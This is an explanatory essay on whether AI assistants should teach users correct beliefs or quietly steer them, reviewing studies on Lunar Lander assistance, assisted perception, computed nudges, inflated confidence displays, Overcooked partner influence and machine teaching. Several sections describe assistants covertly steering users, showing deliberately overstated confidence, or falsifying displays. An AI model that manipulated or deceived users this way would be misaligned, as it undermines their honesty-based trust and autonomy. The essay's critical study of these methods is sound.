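# Teaching users or steering them: two strategies for helpful AI assistants

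## A user with a mistaken picture of the world, and two ways to help

AI assistants help people drive, order medical tests, cook and write software. These users have a picture of how the world will respond to their actions, and that picture is sometimes wrong. An assistant that detects the mistake can correct it, or leave it alone and arrange for a good result anyway. Roboticists, education researchers, psychologists and economists have all studied this choice, mostly in separate literatures and using different terms.

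A toy example illustrates most of the problem. A cart on a straight track moves two metres for every unit of push, but its user believes it moves one. To travel six metres, the user pushes six units and ends up at twelve metres.

One kind of assistant sees the user's push of 6, works out that the user wants the cart to reach the six-metre mark, and applies a push of 3 instead, so the cart stops there. Another kind gives the cart a push of 1 and lets the user watch it roll two metres. The user then knows to push 3 and does the rest alone.

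The user's *internal model* is what they believe about how the cart responds. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) uses nearly the same term for a person's beliefs about how actions affect the environment. The goal is not part of the internal model, because this user wants to travel six metres whatever they believe about pushing. A *misconception* is a specific false belief in the internal model that causes repeated errors. Here, the user is wrong about a single number, the metres the cart moves per unit of push, but has many true beliefs, such as that a harder push moves the cart further.

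*Teaching* is help meant to bring the user's internal model closer to the truth. *Steering* is help that leads to a good result without changing that model. To do either, an assistant usually needs a *learner model*, which is a model of what the user believes and how the user updates those beliefs.

### Why a sensible person pushes 6

The user who pushes 6 has done the arithmetic correctly with a wrong number. Reddy and colleagues base their whole method on the observation that an action can look poor in the real world and still be close to the best choice given what the person believes. They mention drivers who skid on icy roads, and an older finding that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when judging flying objects.

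To make the idea precise, researchers describe a person's behaviour with a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2012), in *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions*, use this one:

p(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is how well the person expects action a to turn out in situation s, given their own beliefs, which may be false. The number β sets how reliably they pick the action that looks best to them, from choosing at random when β = 0 to almost always picking it when β is high.

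For the cart, let Q be minus the number of metres by which the user expects to miss, and let β be 1. Someone who believes the cart moves one metre per unit of push expects a push of 6 to land exactly and a push of 3 to fall three metres short, so they are about 20 times as likely to push 6 as to push 3 (e³ ≈ 20). Someone who knows it moves two metres per unit expects a push of 3 to land exactly and a push of 6 to overshoot by six metres, so they are about 400 times as likely to push 3 as to push 6 (e⁶ ≈ 400). Both people follow the same rule with the same β and differ only in the belief used to calculate Q.

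Q normally includes results beyond the next moment, weighted by a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of a result for every step it lies in the future. With a factor of 0.9, a result ten steps away keeps about a third of its weight; with 0.5 it keeps about a thousandth. The user's planning has a discount factor, as in the model that Rafferty and colleagues use. An assistant can have one too, which *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) calls the algorithm's patience. An assistant that counts only the present trip has no reason to use any of it for a demonstration.

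### Errors that come back

A mistaken user who is asked to move the cart four metres moves it eight, and one who is asked to move it ten metres moves it twenty. Anyone who knows the misconception can predict the direction and size of the error.

A user who knows the cart can still miss if their hand slips and delivers 4 when they meant 3. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defines a slip as an action the person did not intend. James Reason's chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* distinguishes slips from mistakes, in which the action goes as planned but the plan is inadequate. In his medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has slipped, while a junior doctor who gives a kidney patient the full dose of an antibiotic, not knowing that kidney disease requires an adjustment, has made a mistake. The junior doctor will presumably make the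 same mistake with the next such patient.

The most exact evidence comes from school arithmetic. *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (VanLehn, 1987) describes pupils' systematic subtraction errors as "bugs", or small local misconceptions. If a pupil makes no careless mistakes, the faulty procedure reproduces the pupil's test answers digit for digit. One bug leads a pupil to borrow from the leftmost column no matter which column needs it, so that 365 − 109 comes out as 166 instead of 256. VanLehn traces this bug to textbooks that introduced borrowing only with two-column sums. In those sums the leftmost column is also the one next to the units, so a pupil could reasonably conclude that borrowing is always done from the leftmost column.

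The two sorts of error are harder to tell apart than the cart example suggests. Slips can follow patterns too. Norman describes meaning to drive to the fish store and arriving home instead, because the two routes are nearly identical. Bugs can also be unstable. VanLehn reports that they appear and vanish over short periods, sometimes in the middle of a test, and that one often replaces another. He attributes this to pupils trying different ways around the same gap in their knowledge. So a recurring error is good evidence of a misconception, but not proof, and a varying error does not rule one out.

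The difference between a slip and a mistaken belief still matters when choosing how to help. People catch many slips as they happen, because the action doesn't match what they intended. The cart's user can't catch their error this way, because they intended to push 6 and did. Explaining the cart to someone whose hand slipped would not help them.

### Working out what someone believes

The standard way for an assistant to tell a misconception from a slip is *Bayes' rule*, which sets out how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Suppose 100 people try the cart for the first time, all wanting to go six metres, and 20 of them hold the misconception. Eighteen of those 20 push 6 and two fumble. Of the 80 who know how the cart works, four push 6 by accident. Since 18 of the 22 people who push 6 hold the misconception, seeing someone push 6 should raise the assistant's estimate that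 they hold it from 20 per cent to about 82 per cent. If the same person then wants to travel ten metres and pushes 10, the estimate rises to about 99 per cent, assuming the same rates of fumbling.

In symbols, with T for a candidate belief about how the cart responds:

p(T | a, s) ∝ p(a | T, s) · p(T)

The last term is the *prior*, how common the belief was before anyone pushed. The middle term, which comes from the policy, is how likely a person who held belief T would be to push this way.

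Rafferty and colleagues tried this on a task close to the cart. Twenty-five people learned to fly a spaceship by pressing buttons whose effects they had to discover, and could record on menus what they thought each button did. The program received only their button presses. The belief it rated most probable matched the one they recorded in 73 per cent of flight plans. When the presses were ambiguous, the program tended to spread its probability over all the beliefs that fitted. That is a decent result for a first method, but it was still wrong for roughly one plan in four, in a laboratory game where the researchers had set the destination.

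The assistant relies heavily on knowing the user's destination, because a well-informed user would also push with 6 to travel twelve metres. An assistant that knows neither the user's goal nor their belief cannot tell from one push whether the user is mistaken or well informed. If it halves the well-informed user's push, that user stops six metres short.

### Three tests

The definitions of teaching and steering depend on what the help is meant to do and what it leaves unchanged. Three tests measure what it does in practice.

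The *belief test* checks whether the user's belief becomes more accurate. The *unaided test* checks whether the user performs better on their own afterward. The *visibility test* checks whether the user can see what the assistant did.

All three have precedents. Salomon (1990), in *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology*, separated what people achieve while working with a computer from the lasting effects of that work on them. In public policy, Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017), in *Nudging and Boosting*, compare "nudges", which steer behaviour (automatic enrolment in a pension plan, for example), with "boosts", which build a competence. If behaviour goes back to what it was when the intervention is removed, they say, the intervention was probably a nudge, though a nudge that acts on people for years may leave a habit behind. On visibility, Herzog and Hertwig (2024), in *Boosting*,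 note that people may never notice a nudge, whereas a boost needs their attention and cooperation.

The demonstration with the cart passes all three tests if the user pays attention. The silent push of 3 fails all three, and it is slightly worse than leaving the belief alone, because the user pushes 6, sees the cart travel six metres, and takes this as confirmation that each unit of push moves the cart one metre.

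For that reason, asking users whether they understand is a poor substitute for the belief test. Reddy and colleagues had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, with and without a steering assistant. Agreement with the statement "I intuitively understood the physics of the game" rose from 4.58 without help to 6.00 with it, on a seven-point scale. But the assistant made the craft respond more as the players already expected, so the higher rating doesn't show that they understood the real physics any better.

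A user can also learn to perform well unaided without correcting their mistaken belief. Someone who memorises "halve every push" will do well alone on this cart without changing their belief about how far a unit of push moves it, and won't know when the trick stops working.

### Hard cases

An assistant can offer a *bare recommendation*, such as "push 3". The user can see it, so it passes the visibility test, but whether it teaches depends on what the user can learn from the result. A user who follows the advice and watches the cart roll six metres has in effect seen a demonstration. Often the result is much less informative. *Fix the Mind, Not the Move* (Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that stops a novice from microwaving an egg and recommends a pot. The novice gets a boiled egg but learns nothing about microwaves. A bare recommendation corrects a misconception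 only when the outcome happens to bear on the false belief.

A *recommendation with an explanation* ("push 3, because each unit moves the cart two metres") is intended to teach. It passes the belief test if the user takes in the explanation, but whether it passes the unaided test has to be measured. Current language models do not reliably provide such explanations. In a cooking example from *BASIS* (2026), a benchmark of how models handle users' false beliefs, the user wrongly assumed that sesame paste belonged in the pot. One model, InternLM, accepted the assumption and suggested egg yolk or cornstarch to bind the mixture. OpenAI's GPT-5 corrected the assumption and suggested a better preparation. InternLM's answer left the false belief in place, as steering does, but it failed as steering because the suggested fixes were inappropriate. Good steering requires an assistant to detect the false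 belief and work around it.

The *simplified display* is harder to classify. Suppose a designer relabels the cart's control in metres. When the user dials 6, the cart now goes six metres, so the designer has made the user's belief that one unit means one metre true by changing the world to fit it. With an ordinary cart, the same user would still end up at twelve metres. Noti and colleagues give a real example: many weather apps show humidity, which people know how to read, although the dew point better captures how uncomfortable the air will feel. They concede that no formal line separates this kind of simplification from manipulation, since in both the algorithm adapts to human limits and gives up some information to do so.

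Some simplified displays lose no information. Herzog and Hertwig give the example of a clinic where 10 of every 100 walk-in patients have sepsis. Eight of those 10 show certain symptoms, and so do 9 of the 90 without sepsis. A patient with the symptoms therefore has an 8 in 17 chance of having sepsis, or 47 per cent, which is easy to see from the counts but hard to see when the same facts are given as percentages. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff cite experiments in which switching to counts improved the reasoning of students, patients, doctors and lawyers, but they class it as a short-term fix for the immediate problem. When other researchers taught people to convert percentages into counts themselves, the skill had not declined after 15 weeks. Both approaches use counts, but only the training helps people when the next figures come as percentages.

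The last assistant *does the whole task*. The user names a destination and the cart goes there. The user knows the assistant did it, so the help is visible in a thin sense, but they never push or miss, so they get no evidence about the cart. Their unaided performance stays the same or gets worse. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) shows how it can get worse, using a mathematical model in which skill grows with practice and decays with delegation, and people delegate more when AI-assisted work looks better than their own. In that model, assistance can raise performance at first but leave it lower in the long run than if there were no AI. The paper derives this result from assumptions rather than from measurements of people.

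### Three positions and four questions

One approach is to steer the user. Reddy and colleagues' assistant infers where the user expected an action to lead, then executes whatever action really leads there. Another approach is to teach, so Hiranaka and colleagues judge help by how closely the user's later behaviour on new tasks matches an expert's. A third approach is a *mixed strategy*, a rule by which an assistant teaches in some cases and steers in others. Noti and colleagues derive such a rule from the assistant's patience and how fast the person learns.

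Four questions divide these positions. The first is whether a lesson is worth the time it takes and the errors people make while they learn, since the benefit comes later, if at all. The second is what happens to the user when the assistant has misjudged the belief, the goal, or the cart. The third is what people can do without help, and how much that matters if help is nearly always available. The fourth is whether the user ever agreed to sit through a lesson, or to have an assistant halve their pushes without telling them.

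## The case for steering: serving the goal without changing the belief

Someone who will ride the cart only once gains little from knowing how it works. A halved push gets them to the right place on the first try. A demonstration uses up a push and takes some attention, and it helps only if the user draws the right conclusion from it.

Proponents of steering argue first that it helps users immediately, without requiring them to study anything. They also argue that teaching would not help some people. Reddy and colleagues observe that someone may know exactly how a system responds but be unable to plan with that knowledge, so they plan with a simpler, false picture instead. For example, a pilot who can write down the equations of motion cannot solve them in the last second before landing.

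The best-known evidence comes from pensions. Automatic enrolment in US retirement plans raised participation among new hires from 49 to 86 per cent, according to figures cited in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), without requiring them to learn about compound interest. In Denmark, automatic contributions worked far better than tax subsidies, which produced about one cent of extra saving per dollar spent. Many savers seem to want this result. *Optimal nudging* (Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, 2020) cites a survey in which 68 per cent of people in US workplace plans thought they were saving too little. But the Danish evidence compares automatic contributions with a financial incentive, so it doesn't show whether they work better than teaching people about saving. Research on AI assistants has the same gap, because it mostly compares steering with no help or with cruder help.

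### Inferring a belief from behaviour

Reddy and colleagues infer what a user believes from tasks whose goals they already know. They start from the same kind of exponential policy as Rafferty and colleagues, and add an equation that ties Q to the internal model:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)], with s′ drawn from T(s′ | s, a)

R is the reward for getting from state s to state s′, γ is the user's discount factor, and V(s′) is how well the user expects to do from s′ onward. T is the internal model, written as the probability the user assigns to each possible next state.

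Researchers who want to find out what someone wants usually assume that T matches the real *dynamics*, the rules by which actions change the world, and search for the R that best explains the person's behaviour. Reddy and colleagues set the tasks, so they know R and instead search for the T that makes the person's actions most probable.

One task is rarely enough to identify what a user believes. Someone who pushes 6 to travel six metres may believe that the cart moves one metre per unit of push, or that distance is the square of the push divided by six. If they then push 10 to travel ten metres, that rules out the second belief, which predicts almost seventeen. In the worst case, the algorithm can fit a single task with an imaginary user who thinks that every action leads straight to the target.

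As a further safeguard, the researchers can require that the effect a user expects from one action be the real effect of another available action. In a simulated grid, this helped when the user had mixed up the keys in the same way on every square, but it was less reliable when the mix-up varied from square to square.

Simulated users are useful here because the researchers know what these users believe. One simulated user believed that the arrow keys set its speed, when they actually set its acceleration, so it kept overshooting the target and swinging back. The algorithm correctly inferred this belief, and with its help the simulated user went directly to the target. But the algorithm learned from 1,000 demonstrations of each of 49 tasks, and few people would supply that many.

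The method also assumes that the belief stays the same while the assistant is learning it. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) studies users whose beliefs shift because they forget. Its program keeps a collection of hypothetical users, each with its own rate of forgetting and possible memories. Each time the real user acts, the program gives more weight to the hypothetical users who would have done the same.

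In a simulated maze, the user had to remember an object and then turn toward the matching exit. The program accurately estimated the user's rate of forgetting in under 100 steps. An assistant can use this estimate to decide whether a small reminder is enough or whether to tell the user which way to go. These users were also simulated, and the program had to be given the maze's rules and the general form of the forgetting in advance.

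### Executing what the user meant

Once the assistant has an estimate of the internal model, this rule picks the action that really leads where the user expected their own to lead:

a = argmin D_KL( T_user(s′ | s, a_user) ‖ T_real(s′ | s, a) )

Here a_user is what the user did and a is what the assistant does instead. D_KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another:

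D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as Q gives less probability to outcomes that P makes likely.

Suppose that the cart's stopping point varies a little from push to push, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of one metre, and that the user expects this variation. For two bell curves of this width, the divergence is half the squared distance between their centres. A user who applies a push of 6 expects the cart to stop around six metres. If the assistant applies a push of a, the cart will stop around 2a metres, so the divergence is (6 − 2a)² / 2. Passing on the user's push unchanged gives a divergence of 18. A push of 4 gives 2, and a push of 3 gives 0, so the assistant applies 3.

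This rule does not use the user's goal. The assistant needs known goals while it is learning the user's belief, but afterwards it can halve a push of 10 without knowing where the user is going. This is an advantage over assistants that must guess the destination first. However, if the user has since learned how the cart works, the assistant will halve their correct pushes too.

Under this rule, the assistant also treats every input as deliberate. If the user's hand slips and the input is 7 instead of 6, the assistant moves the cart seven metres. It corrects for a false belief about the cart, but not for a slip or a poor plan.

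### Lunar Lander with and without help

In the Lunar Lander study, the 12 players had to land between two flags by firing two side thrusters and a main engine. Each played 45 games with help and 45 without, and the researchers varied which came first. Some players therefore used the assistant before they had played any unaided games it could learn from, so it learned from earlier participants instead. The researchers checked afterward that each player's own games led to the same inferred belief.

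To represent what players might believe, Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random versions of the game's physics and looked for those that best explained how people flew. The game's speed was the setting that mattered most. People played as if the game ran slower than it did, which also meant they underestimated gravity.

With the assistant, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less often (p < 0.0001 for both). The craft moved 30 per cent more slowly on average. Players went from 18 actions a minute to 84, and switching quickly between thrusters helped them keep the craft stable.

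Their own ratings suggest that the game remained hard. On a seven-point scale, agreement with "I landed between the flags" rose from 1.92 to 4.00, which is the neutral midpoint. Agreement with "I didn't crash" rose from 1.17 to only 3.00.

People rated "My intended actions were carried out" at 2.75 when the game executed every key press exactly, and at 5.25 when a computer helped by replacing some of their presses with its own. This fits the proponents' view that people usually intend a result, and that the key press is only a means to it.

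Players rated their grasp of the physics higher, and they may indeed have understood the game quite well as they played it with the assistant. Without the assistant, they would face a different game.

The study came close to measuring what would happen then. Some players had 45 assisted games followed by 45 unaided ones. The researchers could have compared their unaided landings with those of players who had not yet had any help, to see whether the assistance had made people better or worse at flying alone. They report only the overall difference between the two conditions, and with about six people in each group, the comparison would have been weak anyway. None of the players received a lesson instead of assistance, so the study can't show whether steering works better than teaching, even for this game.

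### Changing what the user sees

An assistant can also change the display and leave the controls alone. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, built such an assistant for people who misjudge their situation. It estimates the situation, predicts what the user would conclude from each image or message it could show, and shows the one that should bring the user's conclusion closest to its own estimate, again measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

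Suppose a Lunar Lander player reads every tilt as 60 per cent of what the screen shows. When the craft tilts by 10 degrees, the assistant draws the indicator at about 17 degrees, and the player concludes that the tilt is 10. The false picture gives the player a true belief about the current tilt. It doesn't change their habit of underestimating tilt or their internal model of what the thrusters do.

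Something similar would work on the cart, but only by deceiving the user. If a display drew the six-metre mark at three metres, the user would push 3 and arrive at the right place, because a second false belief would cancel out the first. Assisted perception aims to give the user a true belief about the situation and leaves the choice of action to them, so the assistant doesn't need to know what they are trying to do.

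Twelve people tried four versions:

- In a driving game, the picture froze for a quarter of a second at a time. The assistant predicted where the car must be by now and showed that instead. Drivers stayed on the road much better (p < 0.001).
- In a navigation task, people had to work out where they were from messages about nearby objects, some of which were missing from their map. The assistant learned from their movements that they were ignoring the unmapped objects, and mentioned distinctive ones that they knew. They reached the goal faster.
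- In Lunar Lander, the exaggerated indicator reduced the average tilt (p < 0.05), and the assistant learned a different amount of exaggeration for each player.
- When people had to recognise a handwritten digit from one row of pixels at a time, choosing the most informative rows gave 74.2 per cent accuracy, against 71.7 per cent for rows in random order.

The driving game is the best evidence for steering in this group. According to the researchers, drivers could clearly tell that there was a delay, yet they kept steering as if there were none. They couldn't calculate, several times a second, where the car had gone since the picture froze. Long practice might have taught them to do this, but an explanation would not have.

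The Lunar Lander result is weaker. Everyone played without help first and with help second, so practice may account for some of the improvement, although Reddy and colleagues argue that performance jumped when the assistant appeared. They also acknowledge that they couldn't measure people's beliefs, so they can't be sure that better beliefs caused the better results.

In a simulated house, the assistant told a simulated user about landmarks such as gym equipment and showers, whereas an unassisted user mostly heard about walls and floors. With the assistant's help, the probability that the simulated user assigned to its true position rose from roughly 18 to roughly 49 per cent, and it reached its goal every time, up from 73 per cent of the time.

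### Making some things easier to consider

Most nudges, like automatic enrolment, come from a designer's intuition about how people choose. Callaway and colleagues wanted to calculate them instead. They use a *resource-rational* model, which assumes that people weigh the quality of a decision against the effort of reaching it. In this model, a nudge makes some facts easier to consider than others.

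The calculation has four steps. The designer describes the decision as a series of mental operations and how much effort each one takes, lists the changes that are allowed, and writes a formula for how good the outcome is. A computer then searches for the change that scores best.

To test this, Callaway and colleagues gave 150 people a game that made their thinking visible. Players chose among six gambles, each with three possible payoffs. Some payoffs were hidden, and revealing one cost between one and four points. In every game the researchers took six points off the costs of revealing payoffs, either at random or where the model predicted it would help most. Players earned 81.55 points a game with random discounts. With the model's discounts, they earned 89.66 and spent less on revealing payoffs, 3.48 points instead of 3.99.

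One objection to the nudge is that the computer had to know all the payoffs to decide which ones to make easier to check, and an assistant that knows them all can simply name the best gamble. The case for the nudge has to be that it leaves the decision with the player, who can still check other payoffs and choose a different gamble. That matters more when the assistant knows the facts but is unsure what the person wants, whereas in this game everyone wanted points.

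The designer also chooses the formula that defines a good outcome. Callaway and colleagues list a few options, including the quality of the person's choice and the probability that the person takes one particular action. They consider it an advantage that the goal must be written down, where others can inspect it, but the search works just as well for a goal the person doesn't share.

The fuller version of the framework, *Optimal Nudging for Cognitively Bounded Agents* (2023), also accounts for the known effects of defaults, suggested alternatives and highlighting. In its harder test of calculated nudges, every game began with six values on display. Three were random, and the other three were also random, the most extreme on the board, or chosen by the model. The model's choices improved decisions more than the random or extreme values did.

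Researchers have since run these experiments on AI agents, which increasingly make choices for people. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) repeats the 2023 design with language models. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* compares how people and models respond to a highlighted row in a table of prizes. People looked at the highlighted row first 94 per cent of the time when it was the most informative row, and 57 per cent of the time when it was not. When it was not, Gemini 2.5 Pro still looked there first 86 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Mini 95 per cent, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ significantly from people.

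A nudge leaves people some freedom to choose. They partly resisted a highlight that pointed to the wrong place, but more than half still followed it. Whether a nudge helps therefore depends on how much its designer knows. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, analyse medical decisions in which people misjudge probabilities. They conclude that finding the best policy takes extensive knowledge that planners rarely have, and that economists should treat the planner's rationality as limited too.

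### Overstating confidence

Some assistants give a confidence figure with their advice. These figures are usually meant to be *calibrated*, so that 70 per cent of the answers given with 70 per cent confidence are right. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) found that people can do better when the assistant overstates its confidence.

People often ignore good advice. In the first round of the study, participants answered a question, saw the advice and could then revise their answer. The questions were about the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a comment was sarcastic, and a person's income. The advice was right about 80 per cent of the time, and participants knew this, but they changed their answers only about half the time. The advice was the average answer of an earlier group of people, which the researchers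 used as a stand-in for an AI.

From these data they trained a model that predicts whether a person will react to a piece of advice and how far they will move. They then searched for the distortion of the confidence figure that would make people's final answers most accurate:

displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α·|A| + β)))

A is the original confidence on a log-odds scale, where an even chance is 0. With α = 1 and β = 0, the displayed confidence equals the original. With α = 1 and β = 1, an answer with 60 per cent confidence is shown at 80 per cent, and no answer is shown below 73 per cent. The recommended answer never changes. The best setting had a large β, which suggests that people disregard advice shown with confidence below some threshold.

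The researchers then randomly assigned new participants to see honest or inflated confidence figures. In the United States, the inflated figures improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In Britain, they raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on the paintings and 1.7 on the cities. Across both countries, the improvement was statistically significant (p < 0.01).

The inflated figure's effect on people's beliefs is unclear. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest that people may not grasp what a figure like 70 per cent implies. If so, a higher figure could work like the exaggerated tilt indicator and leave people with about the right degree of trust. But the researchers chose the distortion to maximise accuracy and did not measure how much people ended up trusting the advice. The distortion could equally have worked by making people trust the advice too much on questions where it happened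 to be better than their own judgement.

The advice was usually better than people's own judgment. On the paintings, people alone were right 64 per cent of the time and the advice 90 per cent. The benefit was smaller on tasks where the advice was less accurate. The study did not include experts, who may know more than the assistant, and it did not follow people long enough for them to notice that the confident advice was sometimes wrong. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead users and say they don't intend it for practical use.

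### Steering a partner

When a person and a machine share a task, the machine can steer the person by how it does its own part of the work. Hong, Levine and Dragan studied this in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), using a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. They changed the scoring so that a soup counted double if the human partner delivered it, or if it contained only tomatoes. A partner who plays by the ordinary rules, under which all soups are worth the same, will often do the wrong thing.

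The assistant learned from recordings of pairs of people playing, without ever practising on people itself. It used *offline reinforcement learning*, which estimates the long-run value of actions from a fixed set of data. None of the recordings showed a player using a plate to steer the other, but some showed a player putting a plate down on a counter, and others showed a player finding a plate nearby, picking it up and serving the soup. The algorithm gave a high value to having a plate near the partner, because good results had followed from that situation, and so it also gave a high value to putting one there. When the assistant played with real people, it set a plate beside its partner and walked away, and the partner dropped an onion to serve the soup.

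In other kitchens, the assistant blocked the way to the onions until its partner turned to the tomatoes, then went back to its own work. To do this, it had to estimate what the partner was currently trying to do and update that estimate from their recent moves.

With 10 human partners, these assistants earned more than ones that imitated the recordings. To check that the advantage came from changing people's behaviour, Hong and colleagues paired the assistants from the onion experiment with a scripted partner that always fetched onions. All of them did about equally well with this partner, so the better assistant's advantage did not come just from being better at cooking.

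The partner who gives up on onions changes their behaviour without learning why. They may conclude that onions are hard to reach, but not that tomato soup is worth twice as much. If the game had let the assistant talk, it could have explained this in one sentence, and the partner could have used that knowledge in any kitchen. Blocking makes more sense when explaining is impossible or too slow. Hong and colleagues also warn that an assistant with the wrong objective would steer people toward worse results in the same way.

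Chess shows what an assistant may have to give up to suit a weaker partner. The strongest engines make moves that most people cannot follow up. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) formed teams of one strong and one weak engine and had the teams play each other. A coin toss before every move decided which teammate would make it. The weak engine was Maia, which imitates human players, here those at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site. The strong engine was usually Leela, an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero.

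The researchers built three alternatives to Leela. One searches ahead using only moves that Maia would likely make. Another looks two moves ahead, considers each player who might make those moves, and picks the move with the best average result. The third is a version of Leela with extra training on mixed-team games.

All three were better partners than Leela. The one that looks two moves ahead did best in the coin-toss game, with 66.5 per cent of the points, but it took only 14 per cent when it played ordinary chess alone against Leela. In the coin-toss game, its own moves were slightly worse than Leela's and lost an average of 1.37 points of winning probability, compared with 1.16 for Leela. But the Maia on its team lost only 3.37 points a move, compared with 4.21 for the Maia on Leela's team.

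Part of that difference comes from traps the new engines set for the weak player on the other side. This part is irrelevant to a person who wants assistance with their own task. In a variant where the strong engine picks the type of piece and Maia picks the move, the most successful engine made its own partner play slightly worse, but won because its opponents made more mistakes.

All the partners in these experiments were programs. The test that came closest to using people involved 23 versions of Maia, each trained to imitate a particular player. The two-move engine, which used a generic model of players at a similar level, beat Leela when paired with 18 of them, although its median score fell to 53.3 per cent. When Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with an engine of equal strength but a very different style, the engines designed for Maia lost their advantage or did worse than Leela.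 The assistant had to be designed for the kind of mistakes its partner would make, as well as for its partner's strength.

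## The theory of teaching: how few well-chosen examples correct a belief

Teaching has to suit the person too, because the same demonstration can correct one learner's belief and leave another's unchanged. A teacher who knows the truth and how the learner draws conclusions can sometimes teach with two examples what would otherwise take a thousand. *Machine teaching*, a branch of computer science, studies how few examples are enough. Psychologists have a related theory, *Bayesian pedagogy*, in which teacher and learner each reason about the other. Tests of both theories on people have had mixed results.

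### Choosing the cheapest data

A machine-learning program receives data and looks for a belief that fits. In machine teaching, the teacher already has the belief and looks for data that will lead the learner to it. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, write the problem like this:

choose D to minimise TeachingRisk(θ̂) + η · TeachingCost(D), where θ̂ = Learner(D)

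D is the set of examples, and θ̂ is the belief the learner forms from them. The teaching risk measures how far this belief is from the target. The teaching cost is often just the number of examples, but it can also include how hard each one is to take in. η sets how much accuracy the teacher will give up to lower this cost. A teacher can also look for the examples with the lowest teaching cost that keep the error below some limit, or for those that produce the most accurate belief without exceeding a given teaching cost.

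For the cart, the belief is how many metres it rolls per unit of push, the target is 2, and an example is a push together with the distance the cart rolls. A *teaching set* is any set of examples that leads the learner to the target.

In the cart example, the teacher could simply say the number. Zhu and colleagues consider harder cases, such as a geologist who can tell igneous from sedimentary rock but can't transfer that judgement directly to a student. She has to choose rocks to show, and to choose them well she needs a learner model. If that model is wrong, the examples she thinks are best may teach the student something else.

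The mathematics works equally well when the target is false. An attacker who knows how a spam filter adjusts itself can send it emails that shift its threshold until certain spam gets through. Zhu and colleagues count this as machine teaching in which the student, here the filter, is unaware of the teacher.

### Two examples instead of a thousand

Suppose the cart tips over if the push exceeds some limit between 0 and 10 units, and the user wants to know that limit to within 0.01.

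A user who tries pushes at random learns slowly. The limit could be anywhere between the hardest safe push and the gentlest one that tipped the cart. After n pushes, the average gap between neighbouring pushes is about 1/n of the range, so locating the limit to within a thousandth of the range takes about 1,000 pushes.

A user who chooses their own pushes can do much better by starting at 5. If the cart tips, the limit is below 5 and the next push should be 2.5; if it stays upright, the next should be 7.5. Each push halves the remaining range, so after n pushes the error has shrunk in proportion to 1/2ⁿ. Ten pushes are enough because they narrow the range by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

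A teacher who knows that the limit is 7 needs only two pushes to show it to the user, one at 6.995, where the cart stays upright, and one at 7.005, where it tips. If the user wanted to know the limit to within a millionth of the range instead of a thousandth, the teacher would still need only two pushes, placed closer together.

The two examples work only if the user already believes that there is a single limit. Someone who thinks the cart might also tip at certain gentle pushes learns nothing about those pushes from the examples. The user must also be able to tell 6.995 from 7.005 and remember which was which, and people have trouble with this.

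### Teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1995) turned this count into a general measure. They imagined a learner who starts with a list of possible beliefs, crosses out every belief that contradicts an example, and has no preference among the rest. A set of examples teaches a belief if that belief is the only one left. The *teaching dimension* of a belief is the number of examples in the smallest set that teaches it, and the teaching dimension of a class of beliefs is the largest among its members.

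Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, illustrate this with the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and a cut-off at or above which numbers pass. To teach that the cut-off is 9, the teacher shows that 8 fails and 9 passes. To teach that nothing passes, the teacher only needs to show that 10 fails. The hardest cut-offs take two examples, so the teaching dimension of the class is 2.

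If the cut-off can be any number, no finite set of examples can teach it to this learner exactly, so the teaching dimension is infinite. However close together the two examples are, infinitely many cut-offs fit between them, and the learner has no way to choose. A learner that always picks the midpoint between the two examples can learn the exact cut-off from just those two. The number of examples needed therefore depends on how the learner chooses among beliefs that fit, as well as on how many beliefs there are.

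Liu and Zhu calculated the teaching dimension for several learners that predict from weighted sums. One of them, *ridge regression*, predicts a number and penalizes large weights. It can learn any exact set of weights, however many there are, from one example, or from two if the rule also includes a constant offset. Without the penalty, a learner would need as many examples as there are weights. Ridge regression needs fewer because the penalty sets to zero any part of the weights that the example does not determine.

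A *support vector machine* sorts things into two categories by drawing a boundary between them. It can learn the boundary from one example, or from two with an offset. Learning the exact weights, without an offset, takes

⌈λ · ‖θ*‖²⌉ examples,

where λ is the strength of its preference for small weights, ‖θ*‖² is the sum of the squared target weights, and the brackets mean rounding up. If that sum is 4, the teacher needs four examples when λ is 1 and forty when λ is 10. With ridge regression, the teacher can overcome a strong preference by exaggerating the number attached to a single example. A category label can't be exaggerated, so the teacher has to add more examples.

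### How many pushes correct the cart user

Suppose first that the user considers only proportional rules, in which the distance is k times the push. If the assistant gives the cart a push of 1 and it rolls two metres, the user can conclude from this one demonstration that k is 2.

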